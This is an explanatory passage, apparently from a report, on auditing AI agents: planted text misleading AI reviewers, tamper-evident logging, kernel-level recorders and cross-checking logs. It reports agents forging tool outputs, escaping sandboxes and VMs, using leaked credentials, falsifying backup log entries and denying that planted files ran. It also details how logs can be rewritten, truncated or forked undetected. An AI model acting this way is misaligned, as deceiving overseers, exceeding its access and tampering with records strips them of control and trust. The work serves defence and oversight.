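At the first handover, the reviewer sends its summary to an analyst. The summary gives the correct time, page and size of the download, and the analyst copies it into the case file without opening the log. At the second handover, another agent uses the case file to write a timeline. It looks up the address, correctly finds that the address belongs to the agency, and writes that the download came from the agency's network. At the third handover, the shop's manager reads the timeline and suspends the agency. Staff block the agency's address but not the intruder's.

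The analyst could have stopped the error at the first handover by comparing the address in the summary with the address field in the original entry. A simple program could make the same comparison, and planted text could not make it skip the check. At the second handover, the agent could still have looked up the entry, but only if the case file identified it. By the third, the manager had two documents that agreed and little reason to ask for the log, which may have expired.

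The agreement between the documents is worthless as evidence, because both depend on the same reading of one entry. If the manager overlooks this, the effect can be large. Suppose the manager first puts the probability that the agency was involved at 10%, and a report naming the agency is four times as likely if the agency was involved as if it wasn't. After n independent reports, the odds are

odds after = odds before × 4ⁿ

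One report raises the probability to 31%. If the manager counts the summary, the case file and the timeline as three independent reports, the probability rises to 88%, even though all three repeat the same report.

*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines cases where software extracts text from a file correctly, but the AI system analysing the file for malware gives that text more weight than it deserves. For example, a string that names a password-stealing function doesn't prove that the program steals passwords. The system may also obey the text as an instruction, count several views of the same text as separate evidence, or save a guess as a note and later reuse it as an established fact. The last two errors can happen even when the file contains no instructions.

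### Which safeguards researchers have tested

Every later check depends on preserving the original evidence. SentinelLABS advises developers to be ready to keep hostile content out of the model entirely. They can do this and still preserve the original if the model reads a processed copy. The original helps only if someone looks at it, and there seems to be no published measurement of how often investigators do, or of how many errors they catch when they do.

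Better evidence supports limiting what a reviewer can do. Santos-Grueiro built 20 harmless programs, each with a clean version and a version containing planted text, and gave them to two models. The models proposed an unsafe action in 35 of the 40 cases with planted text and in none of the 40 clean cases. When the system presented the text strictly as data, they still made 15 unsafe proposals. A separate program then checked each proposal against what the analyst had authorised, blocking all 15 and allowing all 40 legitimate requests. Nakajima's recommendation to use the investigator role follows the same principle of limiting the reviewer's actions, but the slides give no trial results for it.

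Requiring findings to cite specific entries is less effective than it sounds. Santos-Grueiro tested an automated check that each finding cited enough records of the right kind, and a stricter version that counted records with the same origin only once. Santos-Grueiro ran both versions on the same draft reports, first from the 20 programs and then from 16 new ones. The drafts for the new programs combined the output of three code-analysis tools.

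| Draft reports | How the program counted citations | False findings accepted | Supported findings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 programs | Each record separately | 23 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| First 20 programs | Records grouped by origin | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| 16 new programs, three tools | Each record separately | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| 16 new programs, three tools | Records grouped by origin | 0 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

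The simple count was less reliable with more tools. For eight of the new programs, Santos-Grueiro also tested drafts based on one tool at a time, and none had enough citations for the false finding to be accepted. When the three tools' output was combined, their views of the same planted text looked like corroboration.

Grouping evidence by origin requires the system to record where each piece came from, outside the model's reach. The method can't reveal a connection that nobody recorded, and Santos-Grueiro warns that later checks can't reliably recover connections once a system has turned them into ordinary text. This happened when the analyst at the shop copied the summary into the case file. The final report also has to follow the check's decision. Santos-Grueiro had a fixed program write the report from the checked findings, because a model writing freely could have put a rejected claim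 back in.

Santos-Grueiro designed the safeguard most relevant to the shop's second and third handovers. It is meant to keep a saved guess marked as a guess until new evidence supports it. In the experiment, the marks survived storage and retrieval, but neither model tried to turn a guess into a confirmed finding without new evidence, so the safeguard's ability to block this remains untested. The experiment also covered only one cycle of saving and reusing a note, while a real case file may go through many handovers over several weeks.

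A second reading helps most if the planted text can't influence it. Another AI model may resist text that misled the first, but it is still exposed to that text. The same exposure would have limited a second model's value to Wijk and colleagues, who relied on one AI model to read most of the OpenAI transcripts. For a log, the second reading can be a plain search of the address field. For malware, investigators can run the program on an isolated machine and record what it does. Gaslight's false error messages would not change that record, though malware can defend itself in other ways. Skynet, for example, looked for signs of a virtual machine, which analysts often use for such tests. Nobody seems to have measured how many false findings this kind of second reading catches. If the two readings disagree, a person should go back to the original evidence, because a third model that sees only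 the two reports can't determine which is right.

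## Tamper-evident logs and the Agent Flight Recorder

Going back to the original evidence helps only if nobody has changed it since. In a tamper-evident log, a later change to an entry leaves a mismatch that anyone checking the log can find. Researchers developed the methods for ordinary computers from the 1990s on, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) applies them to AI agents. None of these methods can stop someone from deleting a log. Schneier and Kelsey pointed out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) that preventing deletion takes write-once hardware, such as a paper printout.

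### A chain of four entries

The basic tool is a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. A hash chain applies the function to each entry together with the value before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the text of entry i, H is the hash function, || means "joined to", and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the shop's deployer logs in to the database (m₁), deletes the address table (m₂), updates the delivery fee (m₃) and logs out (m₄). The log stores each entry with its hash. To check entry 3, an auditor calculates H(h₂ || m₃) from the stored h₂ and m₃ and compares the result with the stored h₃.

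Someone then changes the second entry to say that the deployer backed up the address table. The outcome depends on how much else that person rewrites.

| What the attacker rewrites | Check of entry 1 | Check of entry 2 | Check of entry 3 | Check of entry 4 | Stored h₄ against a copy held elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₂ | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Same |
| m₂ and h₂ | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Same |
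| m₂, h₂ and h₃ | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Same |
| m₂, h₂, h₃ and h₄ | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Different |

Each repair moves the failure to the next entry, until the attacker repairs the last entry and no failure remains. The attacker needs no secret, because the hash function is public. Bindschaedler and colleagues' program took about 48 millionths of a second to record and chain one event. At that speed, an attacker could rewrite a million entries in under a minute.

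Only the outside copy of h₄ exposes a complete rewrite. The copy takes up just 32 bytes but covers the whole log up to that point, because h₄ depends on every entry before it. It must be kept out of the attacker's reach, so a second file on the live server would not be enough. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls an agent's permissions from a separate machine, lets operators fetch the latest hash value and store it in a public log or in cloud storage that forbids changes. Its description acknowledges that only such a copy can reveal a rewrite of the entire log by someone with enough privileges.

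An operator can keep a chain intact without storing sensitive data forever. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a hash of each entry's content, and the encrypted content is stored alongside it. The chain therefore still verifies after the operator erases content whose retention period has ended. An auditor could then see that a decision was made and what the outcome was, but could no longer read the details.

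### Erasing the key after each entry

Between one outside copy and the next, the newest part of the chain is unprotected. Forward integrity, a property that Bellare and Yee defined in 1997, closes some of this gap. The logging program adds a message authentication code (MAC) to each entry, a tag that only someone with a secret key can calculate. After each entry, the program replaces the key with the key's own hash and erases the old one. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, leaving out its encryption, works like this:

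zᵢ = MAC(aᵢ, hᵢ)

aᵢ₊₁ = H(aᵢ)

A trusted machine elsewhere knows the first key and can calculate all the others from it. An intruder who takes over the shop's server after the fourth entry finds only a₅, and cannot calculate a₂, a₃ or a₄ from it because nobody can run the hash function backwards. The intruder can still change the second entry and recalculate the chain, but cannot produce the matching tags.

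Auditors have to check every tag. Schneier and Kelsey let a less trusted reviewer ask the trusted machine to check only the latest tag, reasoning that it authenticates all the earlier entries. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), Ma and Tsudik showed that this shortcut is unsafe. An intruder with a₅ can alter m₂, recalculate the chain up to a new fifth entry, and give that entry a valid tag. Auditors can detect the false tags on entries 2 to 4 only by checking them individually.

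Entries written after the break-in have no protection, because the intruder then controls what the machine logs. Forward integrity is therefore a poor fit for some AI agents, since it assumes an honest period before the break-in. The shop's deployer has had administrator rights on the live server since its first step. If it was scheming from the start, or read planted instructions in its first input, there was no honest period, and it could have copied the first key before the program erased it. The key has to be in a process or device that the agent cannot read, even if the log is on the agent's machine.

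### Deleting the newest entries

An intruder often wants first to remove the last few entries, because they record the break-in. If the intruder deletes the third and fourth entries along with their tags, the two remaining entries still form a valid log. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack.

Schneier and Kelsey disagree with Ma and Tsudik about how easily the trusted machine would notice a truncation. Schneier and Kelsey expected it to notice at the next contact, because the intruder cannot add valid entries in place of the missing ones. Ma and Tsudik object that the trusted machine does not know how many entries to expect, since most systems log events when they happen rather than at a fixed rate. Much depends on what the logged machine was doing, because the log can't grow after a truncation. That would look odd for an agent in the middle of a job but normal for a server at night.

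Schneier and Kelsey's own remedy is a closing entry, after which the program erases the last key. An intruder cannot forge a closing entry earlier in the log, so a finished log without one is suspect. This doesn't help while the log is still open. Ma and Tsudik instead fold all the tags into one:

tᵢ = F(aᵢ, mᵢ, tᵢ₋₁)

F combines the new entry's tag with the old total. The program keeps only the newest total, t, so after four entries t₂ no longer exists. The intruder would need t₂ to pass off the first two entries as the whole log.

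However, a failed check no longer shows which entry changed. Nitro, a logging system presented in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025), reduces this problem by periodically saving a copy of the running tag, so that an auditor can narrow down where the change occurred. An unencrypted saved tag would give the intruder the t₂ needed for truncation, so Nitro encrypts each saved tag with a value that it then overwrites.

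### Proving that one entry belongs to a log

With a hash chain, the shop cannot prove to its insurer that a particular entry is genuine without handing over something for every later entry as well. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arrange the hashes in a tree instead. For the four entries at the shop, the calculation is

left = H(H(m₁) || H(m₂))

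right = H(H(m₃) || H(m₄))

root = H(left || right)

The insurer holds only the root. To prove that the deletion, m₂, is in the log, the shop supplies m₂ and two hashes, H(m₁) and "right". The insurer hashes m₂, combines it with H(m₁) to get "left", combines "left" with "right", and compares the result with the root. The other three entries stay private.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, plus the entry itself. A chain of the same length would need about half a million hashes on average, or roughly 17 megabytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach give proof sizes of 800 megabytes for a chain and 3 kilobytes for their prototype, whose proofs also cover the path to the newest entry.

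The insurer can also use the tree to check that nobody has rewritten old entries as the log grew. When the shop's log goes from four entries to eight, the old tree becomes the left half of the new one. The shop only has to supply the hash of the right half. If the insurer combines the old root with this hash and gets the new root, the first four entries are unchanged.

This second proof matters because Crosby and Wallach never trust the logging system, whereas forward integrity depends on the system being trustworthy until a break-in. Their assumption fits cases where the harness supplier is dishonest or the agent controls the log from the beginning. Either one might keep two histories and show one to the shop and the other to the insurer. The shop and the insurer would find out only by comparing the roots they had received.

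Someone therefore has to compare the roots. Crosby and Wallach stress that a logger can freely change the entries under a root if it knows that nobody will check that root. They suggest that auditors could check a random selection, which works well against frequent tampering. If auditors check one root in ten, a logger that falsifies 30 roots has a 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, chance of escaping detection, but the chance rises to 90% if it falsifies only one. An agent that wants to hide a single deletion may need to falsify only one root.

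Their tree also helps somewhat against flooding. Whoever submits an entry can flag it as important, and the flags become part of the hashes. An auditor can then ask for all flagged entries and receive a proof that the logger has left none out, however many harmless status checks surround them. At the shop, something other than the deployer would have to set the flags, because otherwise the deployer could leave the deletion unflagged.

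### What the Agent Flight Recorder records

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine a chain, a tree and an outside copy in a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. It intercepts an agent's tool calls and writes eight kinds of information about each:

- the action the model proposed
- the policy checks it went through and their results
- any human approval, with the approver's identity
- the command that the software sent to the tool
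- the result or error
- the documents and earlier outputs the agent had used, and whether it was working in a test or live environment
- the versions of the agent's code and tools
- the agent that requested the action, if another one did

At the shop, the last field would let an investigator trace the deployer's deletion to the coder's request, because it contains the hash of the matching entry in the coder's log. The policy and approval fields would record a blocked first attempt.

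The recorder deliberately omits the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning differs from model to model, that it may contain private or proprietary material, and that providers may contractually forbid customers to log it. These are fair reasons, but omitting the reasoning can leave out important evidence. In the OpenAI incident, the agents' reasoning provided much of the evidence about why they forged tool outputs, and sometimes it revealed the forgery itself.

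The recorder encrypts the content of each event with a separate key, derived from a batch key that in turn comes from a single master secret. The operator holds the keys. During an audit, the operator can release the keys for three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. This protects customers' data, but the auditor depends on the operator, who may refuse to release a key or may have lost the content. If a court forces the operator to hand over a batch key, every event in that batch becomes readable.

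### Anchoring on a blockchain

After every 100 events, in the standard configuration, the recorder builds a hash tree over them and links its root to the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ || Rₜ₋₁)

Mₜ is the root of batch t. The recorder sends Rₜ to a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers keep and that no single party can easily rewrite. Each deposit consists of 32 bytes and a pointer to the previous deposit, so no event content becomes public. If someone removes a whole batch, the pointer in the next deposit no longer matches.

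The researchers measured the overhead of each layer on synthetic agent workloads of 10,000 events, and tested whether the system detected changes at ten positions in a log of that size. In the last column, a fork is a second history that shares its beginning with the first.

| Version of the recorder | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Reordering detected | Forks detected |
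|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With the eight fields | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a hash chain as well | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With hash trees as well | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With blockchain anchoring as well | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full Agent Flight Recorder system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event compared with the plain text log. The paper's abstract says it "adds" about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those are totals. One event in a hundred takes around 30 milliseconds because the recorder has to prepare the blockchain transaction, though even that is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for a model's reply. When the researchers replayed 38 events from real coding runs, a very small sample, the full system added about 14 microseconds.

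The detection rates need more caution. The chain alone missed changes to the last entry because no later hash depends on it. It caught the others only because the simulated attacker changed an entry without recalculating the hashes that followed. An attacker who recalculated them, as in the bottom row of the four-entry example, would have defeated both the chain and the unanchored trees. The fork test comes closest to simulating such an attacker. The researchers recorded a complete alternative history and compared it with the anchored roots, and only the anchored version detected the fork. Its 100% detection rate is based on ten forks and mostly confirms that the program implements the mathematics correctly. The test covered forks of history that had already been anchored, so it provides little evidence about the most recent events.

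In a separate test, the researchers searched the logs for evidence of planted failures. A text search for policy checks in the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only the right entry. That advantage comes from the eight fields, so a company could have it without hashes.

### A timestamping authority instead

An operator can anchor a log without a blockchain by sending its hash to a timestamping authority, a service that signs the hash with the current time. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that does this for AI agents. The system signs the complete record of an agent's session, obtains a timestamp under a standard from 2001, and adds the record to a separate hash-tree log for each customer.

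A timestamp from an authority and an entry on a public blockchain both prove that a record existed at a certain time and has not changed since. If the shop and the planner's vendor disagree about who caused the deletion, a timestamp settles the record's age only if both accept the authority that issued it. A public blockchain doesn't require them to agree on an authority, but they still have to establish which account belongs to the operator's recorder.

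A timestamp also gives less protection than a blockchain against an operator who keeps two histories. The authority signs whatever hash it receives, so the operator could have both histories stamped and later show only one. On a blockchain, anyone watching the operator's account would see two conflicting deposits. Companies that use timestamps can make up for this by immediately sending each stamped hash to the other party.

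Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a blockchain is often unnecessary. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and they think a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for two companies with an agreed auditor. The shop already has a contract with its vendor and could name an authority in it, so it would gain little from a blockchain. However, they tested neither alternative. They claim that blockchain anchoring was the only version they evaluated that allowed neutral verification, which is true because they built no other outside anchor.

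Agents can also anchor one another's logs. Schneier and Kelsey proposed that machines regularly enter each other's latest hash values in their own logs. If the planner, the coder and the deployer did this, anyone rewriting the deployer's history would also have to change the other two logs to match, on machines that belong to different companies. This needs no outside authority, but it fails if the same attacker controls all three.

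No anchor can restore a lost log, because the anchored value is only 32 bytes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which also proposes blockchain anchoring for agents, adds that an anchor establishes integrity and time but leaves identity and authorisation to other controls.

### The delay before an entry is safe

An entry is vulnerable to rewriting until either its hash reaches a place the attacker does not control or the program tags the entry and erases the key.

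The first gap is between an event and its entry in the log. An intruder who gains administrator rights quickly enough can change events that the recorder has buffered but not yet hashed, and the Nitro paper cites an experiment in which this worked. Nitro calculates the tag inside the operating system's kernel as each event occurs and replaces the key immediately, so the keys that protect the record of the break-in should be gone by the time the intruder has control.

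A logging system also needs to be fast to avoid dropping events. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, competing systems lost between 31% and 98% of events under heavy load, while Nitro lost almost none. A hash chain doesn't reveal such losses, because the dropped events were never hashed. A flood of events can therefore leave a log that passes verification even though most events are missing.

In the Agent Flight Recorder, the second wait, between the entry and its anchor, depends on the batch size. The researchers calculated the cost of anchoring 100,000 events for an agent that produces one event a second, using assumed prices and transaction sizes measured on a test network. "Layer 2" is a cheaper network that settles its accounts on Ethereum, a large public blockchain.

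| Events per batch | Time covered by one batch | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer 2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

An attacker who takes over the recorder can rewrite everything since the last anchor. On a layer 2 network, small batches are affordable enough that few operators would have reason to accept a 17-minute window. But these times are calculated for an agent that acts at a steady rate. If an agent acts once every five minutes, a batch of 100 takes more than eight hours to fill, so the recorder should also close a batch after a fixed time.

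The wait also grows if the blockchain is unavailable, because the agent keeps working in the meantime. An operator with something to hide might also delay an anchor on purpose. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that an outside party check that anchors arrive regularly, so the protection again depends on a person or program doing this check.

Schneier and Kelsey thought designers should choose the frequency of outside contact based on how often they expect break-ins. They added that a machine with a fast and reliable connection can send each entry to a trusted server as it is created. Most AI agents work online, so their operators can do this. If they do, hashes and anchors mainly protect against whoever runs the receiving server, who may be the operator.

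### What a verified log leaves open

A log can pass every check and still contain false entries, as Dai and colleagues showed with their hash chain on a coding harness.

Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a true entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent emails a document to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation under an employee's name, from the agent's chat window. The firm's policy requires a permission from a separate server, naming the recipient and the attachment, and that server's complete log contains none. The email therefore broke the policy, but a reader who saw only the genuine confirmation could easily conclude that the employee had properly approved it. A verified log also preserves any text that an outsider has planted, and verification does not make an AI reviewer less likely to believe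 that text.

The hardest problem is completeness, which means recording every action. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder does not aim for this, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no record to protect.

Zhao proves that no amount of cryptography on the agent's own log can solve this. The argument compares two possible histories. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both with permission. In the second, it sends the same two and a third without permission, but its log omits the third. The logs are identical, and so are their hashes, signatures and outside anchors, so any rule for judging the log must produce the same result in both cases. If the rule confirms that every email had permission, it is wrong in the second history, so a reliable rule can never confirm the claim from this log alone. However, one email that demonstrably lacked permission is enough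 to disprove the claim.

Bindschaedler and colleagues hope to narrow the gap with hardware that can certify which program it is running. An outsider could then verify that all tool calls went through an unmodified recorder, without trusting the operator. They have not built this, and they expect some risk to remain, for instance if someone steals the hardware's key. A more ordinary way to find a missing entry is to compare the log with a record from a system that the agent does not control. In another of Zhao's examples, an agent's signed and chained log lists three emails with attachments and passes every check, while the firm's mail gateway lists four from the same account. People may also use that account, so the gateway's record cannot show whether the agent sent the fourth.

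## Recording an agent's actions from outside its reach

The mail gateway in Zhao's example could expose the missing email because the agent did not write the gateway's log. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described what such an outside check needs. His reference monitor checks programs' attempts to use data. Programs must be unable to tamper with it, every attempt must pass through it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

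A recorder needs the same three properties as Anderson's monitor, even though it only notes attempts that the monitor could refuse. It must be protected from tampering by the agent, or the record may be false. It must also capture every action, or the record may be incomplete. Finally, it must be small enough to check, because nobody can rule out either problem in a program that is too large.

### Four places to capture an action

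An operator can record an action in the agent's own program, in the tool executor that carries out commands, in the operating system or the host of a virtual machine, or where network traffic leaves or arrives.

| Capture point | What it sees | What it misses | What an agent must control to falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program (the harness) | Prompts, replies, tool calls, perhaps reasoning | What the programs started by a tool call do | The harness or its files |
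| Tool executor | The command requested and the output returned | Side effects, and actions that don't use the tool | The executor, or whatever produces its output |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, connections made | The reason for an action, and events on other machines | Administrator rights on the machine |
| Host of the virtual machine | Traffic and resource use, and more if it inspects the virtual machine | Much of the detail inside the virtual machine | The host |
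| Network gateway | Destinations, times and amounts of data | Everything that stays on the machine | The gateway, or a route around it |
| Receiving service | The request that arrived and what the service did | Who is really using a stolen credential | The service |

The harness records the most about what the agent was trying to do, but only part of what its actions did. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a helper script, which reads the user's private keys and uploads them. The harness records one command and none of the files or hosts involved. An agent's closing report can be even less reliable. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes 62 trials in which a planted file ran. Only 13 of the final reports mentioned the security problem, and three of those denied that the file had run. Independent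 logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions in those three trials.

A separate tool executor's records can reveal false entries in the harness's logs. However, OpenAI's agents learned to control the tool executor in July 2026. Moving the executor out of the agent's container helps only partly, because programs inside the container still produce the output that the executor records.

Recording in the operating system also captures what helper scripts do, but an agent with administrator rights can interfere with the recorder. The shop's deployer has these rights on the live server. Recording from the host of a virtual machine is safer, though not completely safe. OpenAI reports that on 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox.

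The network controls then blocked one of these agents, which got out through the shared package server instead. A gateway would tend to record such traffic as coming from the package server. Receiving services can also misidentify who acted. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), in which some agents used session files from other test runs, points out that most production logs attribute an action to whoever the credential names. Hugging Face's records could therefore have pointed first to the 14 users whose leaked credentials the agents had found.

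None of these places fully meets Anderson's requirements. The gateway is hard for an agent to tamper with because the agent doesn't normally run on it, but many actions never reach it. The kernel is involved in nearly every action on a Linux machine, but it has tens of millions of lines of code, far too many to check completely.

### AgentSight's view from the kernel

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines records of what an agent's model writes with records of what the machine does. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel after the kernel has checked them for safety, so the agent's own program does not need to change.

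AgentSight collects two streams of data. The first is the text that passes between the agent and its model. Because this text is encrypted on the network, AgentSight reads it on the machine, just before encryption or just after decryption. The second contains the programs that start, the files they open and the connections they make. A filter in the kernel keeps only data from the agent and all the programs descended from it.

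AgentSight links a model's reply to an action using three clues: whether the agent started the acting program, directly or through other programs; whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply; and whether details such as a filename appear in both. A second language model then checks the linked trace for anything that looks wrong.

Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on three tasks, three times with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight slowed Claude Code by 3.4% when examining a code repository, 4.9% when writing code and 0.4% when compiling a program. The advertised slowdown of less than 3% is the average of these three figures.

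The AgentSight paper also presents three case studies. In one, a coding agent read a web page with hidden instructions and sent a file listing the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model correctly identified an attack. In another, AgentSight detected an agent repeating the same failed web search. In the third, six coding agents delayed one another by competing for the same files.

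These cases show that the two streams can be combined to explain an event, but they provide no detection rate or count of false alarms. No agent in these cases tried to deceive the recorder. Zheng and colleagues call the points they observe "tamper-proof", which is true only while the agent cannot take over the kernel. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written, so planted text could mislead it, as it could any other AI reviewer.

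### Actions that happen hours later

A half-second window cannot link a reply to something that happens the next day. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installs a scheduled task and then exits. An hour later, the system's scheduler runs the task, which gives an attacker remote control. The scheduler is not a descendant process of the agent, so AgentSight's filter would drop these events.

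AgentLoupe gives each exchange with the model a label in the kernel. The label passes to every program the agent starts and every file those programs write. If an unrelated program later opens one of the files, it receives the label too. In the test, AgentLoupe traced the attacker's connection back through the scheduled task to the original request. It also traced a command in one session to an instruction that an earlier session had left in a file.

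Bao and colleagues conclude that AgentSight could not have made these links. This conclusion is convincing given its design, but they did not run AgentSight on the two cases. They remeasured its overhead, with five runs per task.

| Task | AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
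| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The two sets of AgentSight figures come from different machines and models, so they don't contradict each other. With so few runs, variation in the model's response time could also explain differences of a few points.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, track processes and files in a similar way but do not read the model's traffic. Their system reconstructed the same scripted chain of events in all 120 runs and slowed a synthetic workload by 0.2 to 3.5%. They state that they assume a trustworthy kernel. Agent-Warden cannot track every way in which programs exchange data, and its marks disappear when the machine restarts.

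### From events to purpose

Even a perfect list of system events does not explain why an agent acted. Bao and colleagues point out that whether writing to the scheduler's file is harmless or malicious depends on the request behind it. Bühler and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent uploaded data to a public website without permission. The upload would look like theft in a network log, but the agent did it to get a web address that it could cite as its source.

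Timing can also link an event to a reply that didn't cause it. If a model replies every ten seconds and each reply opens a half-second window, the windows cover 5% of the time, so about 5% of a background program's events would fall into one by chance. Labels avoid this problem but can spread too far, because a program can pick up a label by opening a file it doesn't use. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often AgentLoupe adds a false link or misses a true one.

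*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested detectors that had only the events to work from. The attacks changed files that store an agent's own state, which agents also change in ordinary work. Falco, a common security monitor, detected 43 of 55 attacks but raised alerts in 21 of 60 ordinary runs. STIDE, which looks for unusual sequences of requests to the kernel, detected all 55 attacks but flagged 58 of the 60 ordinary runs. In a matched comparison of 21 attacks and 21 harmless cases, the records identified the agent as the writer every time, so knowing who wrote the file did not help tell them apart.

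Narrower rules cause fewer false alarms. AgentSpy runs an agent in a small virtual machine and applies fixed rules, such as a ban on reading private keys. Its general rules detected four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs, although the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%. The system also revealed behaviour that ordinary tests missed. Among tasks that the agent passed in all three attempts, it did unrelated work in 18% and read the grading files in 7%.

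AgentSpy records inside the same virtual machine as the agent and copies the files out after the run. The virtual machine protects the host from the agent, but an agent that gained control inside it might be able to change the record.

### Matching a tool call against a network log

An independent record can expose a false entry without explaining the agent's purpose. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported searching in Montreal when its tool call had specified Ashburn. Separate software captured the call, and a program compared it with the agent's account.

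The shop can make the same kind of comparison for the missing address table. Suppose the deployer's tool-call log lists a routine backup, and the database and the backup server are on separate machines. The shop's firewall, which the deployer cannot access, records every connection between the two.

| Detail | Tool-call log | Closest entry in the firewall log |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 03:12:04 | 03:12:05 |
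| Destination | Backup server | Database server |
| Data sent | 48 megabytes | 2 kilobytes |
| Duration | 9 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

The investigator first allows for a difference between the clocks by searching several minutes on either side of the recorded time. The firewall log contains no connection to the backup server in that period. A copy of 48 megabytes could not have reached the server without crossing the firewall, so either the tool-call entry is false or the firewall log is incomplete. The investigator could use the backup server's own log to determine which. The investigator then looks for a tool call that explains the connection to the database and finds none, which suggests that the backup entry replaced a different command. The firewall log cannot show that the two kilobytes contained a command to delete the table, so the investigator still needs the database's log.

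Dai and colleagues tested such two-way comparisons on a larger scale. They kept a second record, or ledger, outside the harness, with all traffic between the harness and the model, every process started and every file changed. An entry found only in the ledger suggested an omission from the harness's record, and an entry found only in the harness's record suggested a fabrication or rewrite. Apart from short rules for each record format, the mechanism took about 230 lines of code, which is much closer to Anderson's idea of something people can check.

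The comparison detected all 28 false records that had passed the hash chain's checks. On new runs with another vendor's model and all rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for fabrications flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers added exceptions for text that the harnesses legitimately handled differently.

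Dai and colleagues also gave the rules to an AI model and asked it to write fabrications that would pass the check. The original check accepted 35 of 100. After a one-line repair, it caught all 50 in a second round. People and models reading only the altered record did much worse.

### Two records that share a weakness

The shop's comparison works only if the deployer cannot change the firewall's log. If the firewall is a program on the live server, the deployer's administrator rights may let it edit both logs. It could then invent a 48-megabyte connection to match the invented backup, and the agreement between the logs would not be evidence that the backup took place.

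Let m be the probability that an agent controls a machine on which both records depend. Let a and b be the probabilities that it falsifies the first and second record in some other way, independently of each other. The probability that both are false is

P = m + (1 − m)ab

If a and b are each 10% and the records share no machine, P is 1%. A 5% chance that the agent controls a shared machine raises P to about 6%. Most of the risk then comes from the shared machine, so protecting each record separately would lower P only slightly.

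The common weakness can also be a program. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues had a harness change failing test results to passing ones before either the model or the record received them. The ledger's copy of the traffic to the model therefore contained the false results too. This copy agreed with the record, and an AI examiner accepted the results as true. But the ledger had also recorded each test process's exit code. These codes revealed the tampering in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, and caused no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering.

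A false tool output like those in the OpenAI transcripts would likewise reach the model and appear in any log of its traffic.

The operator controls both records in Dai and colleagues' system, so an outsider needs a third to check them against. Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the ledger exactly. This kind of check helps the provider's customers, but when OpenAI tests its own models, it is both operator and provider, so its copies would not be independent.

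### Changes proposed after July 2026

OpenAI's plan for its research systems adds recording points that should be harder for agents to reach. High-risk agents must run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network control, and the company is installing more sensors on the host machines. It is also setting up common monitoring of user permissions, networks and the systems that manage its computers. Decoys and automated tests are supposed to reveal controls that have stopped working.

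These are sensible responses to agents that took control of one shared service after another. If OpenAI keeps the sensor data where agents cannot change it, investigators could compare it with the transcripts. But the published plan does not include this comparison, a signed record of commands or a way for outsiders to check the logs. It focuses on containing agents and detecting them quickly, and does little to resolve doubts about whether a transcript matches what ran.

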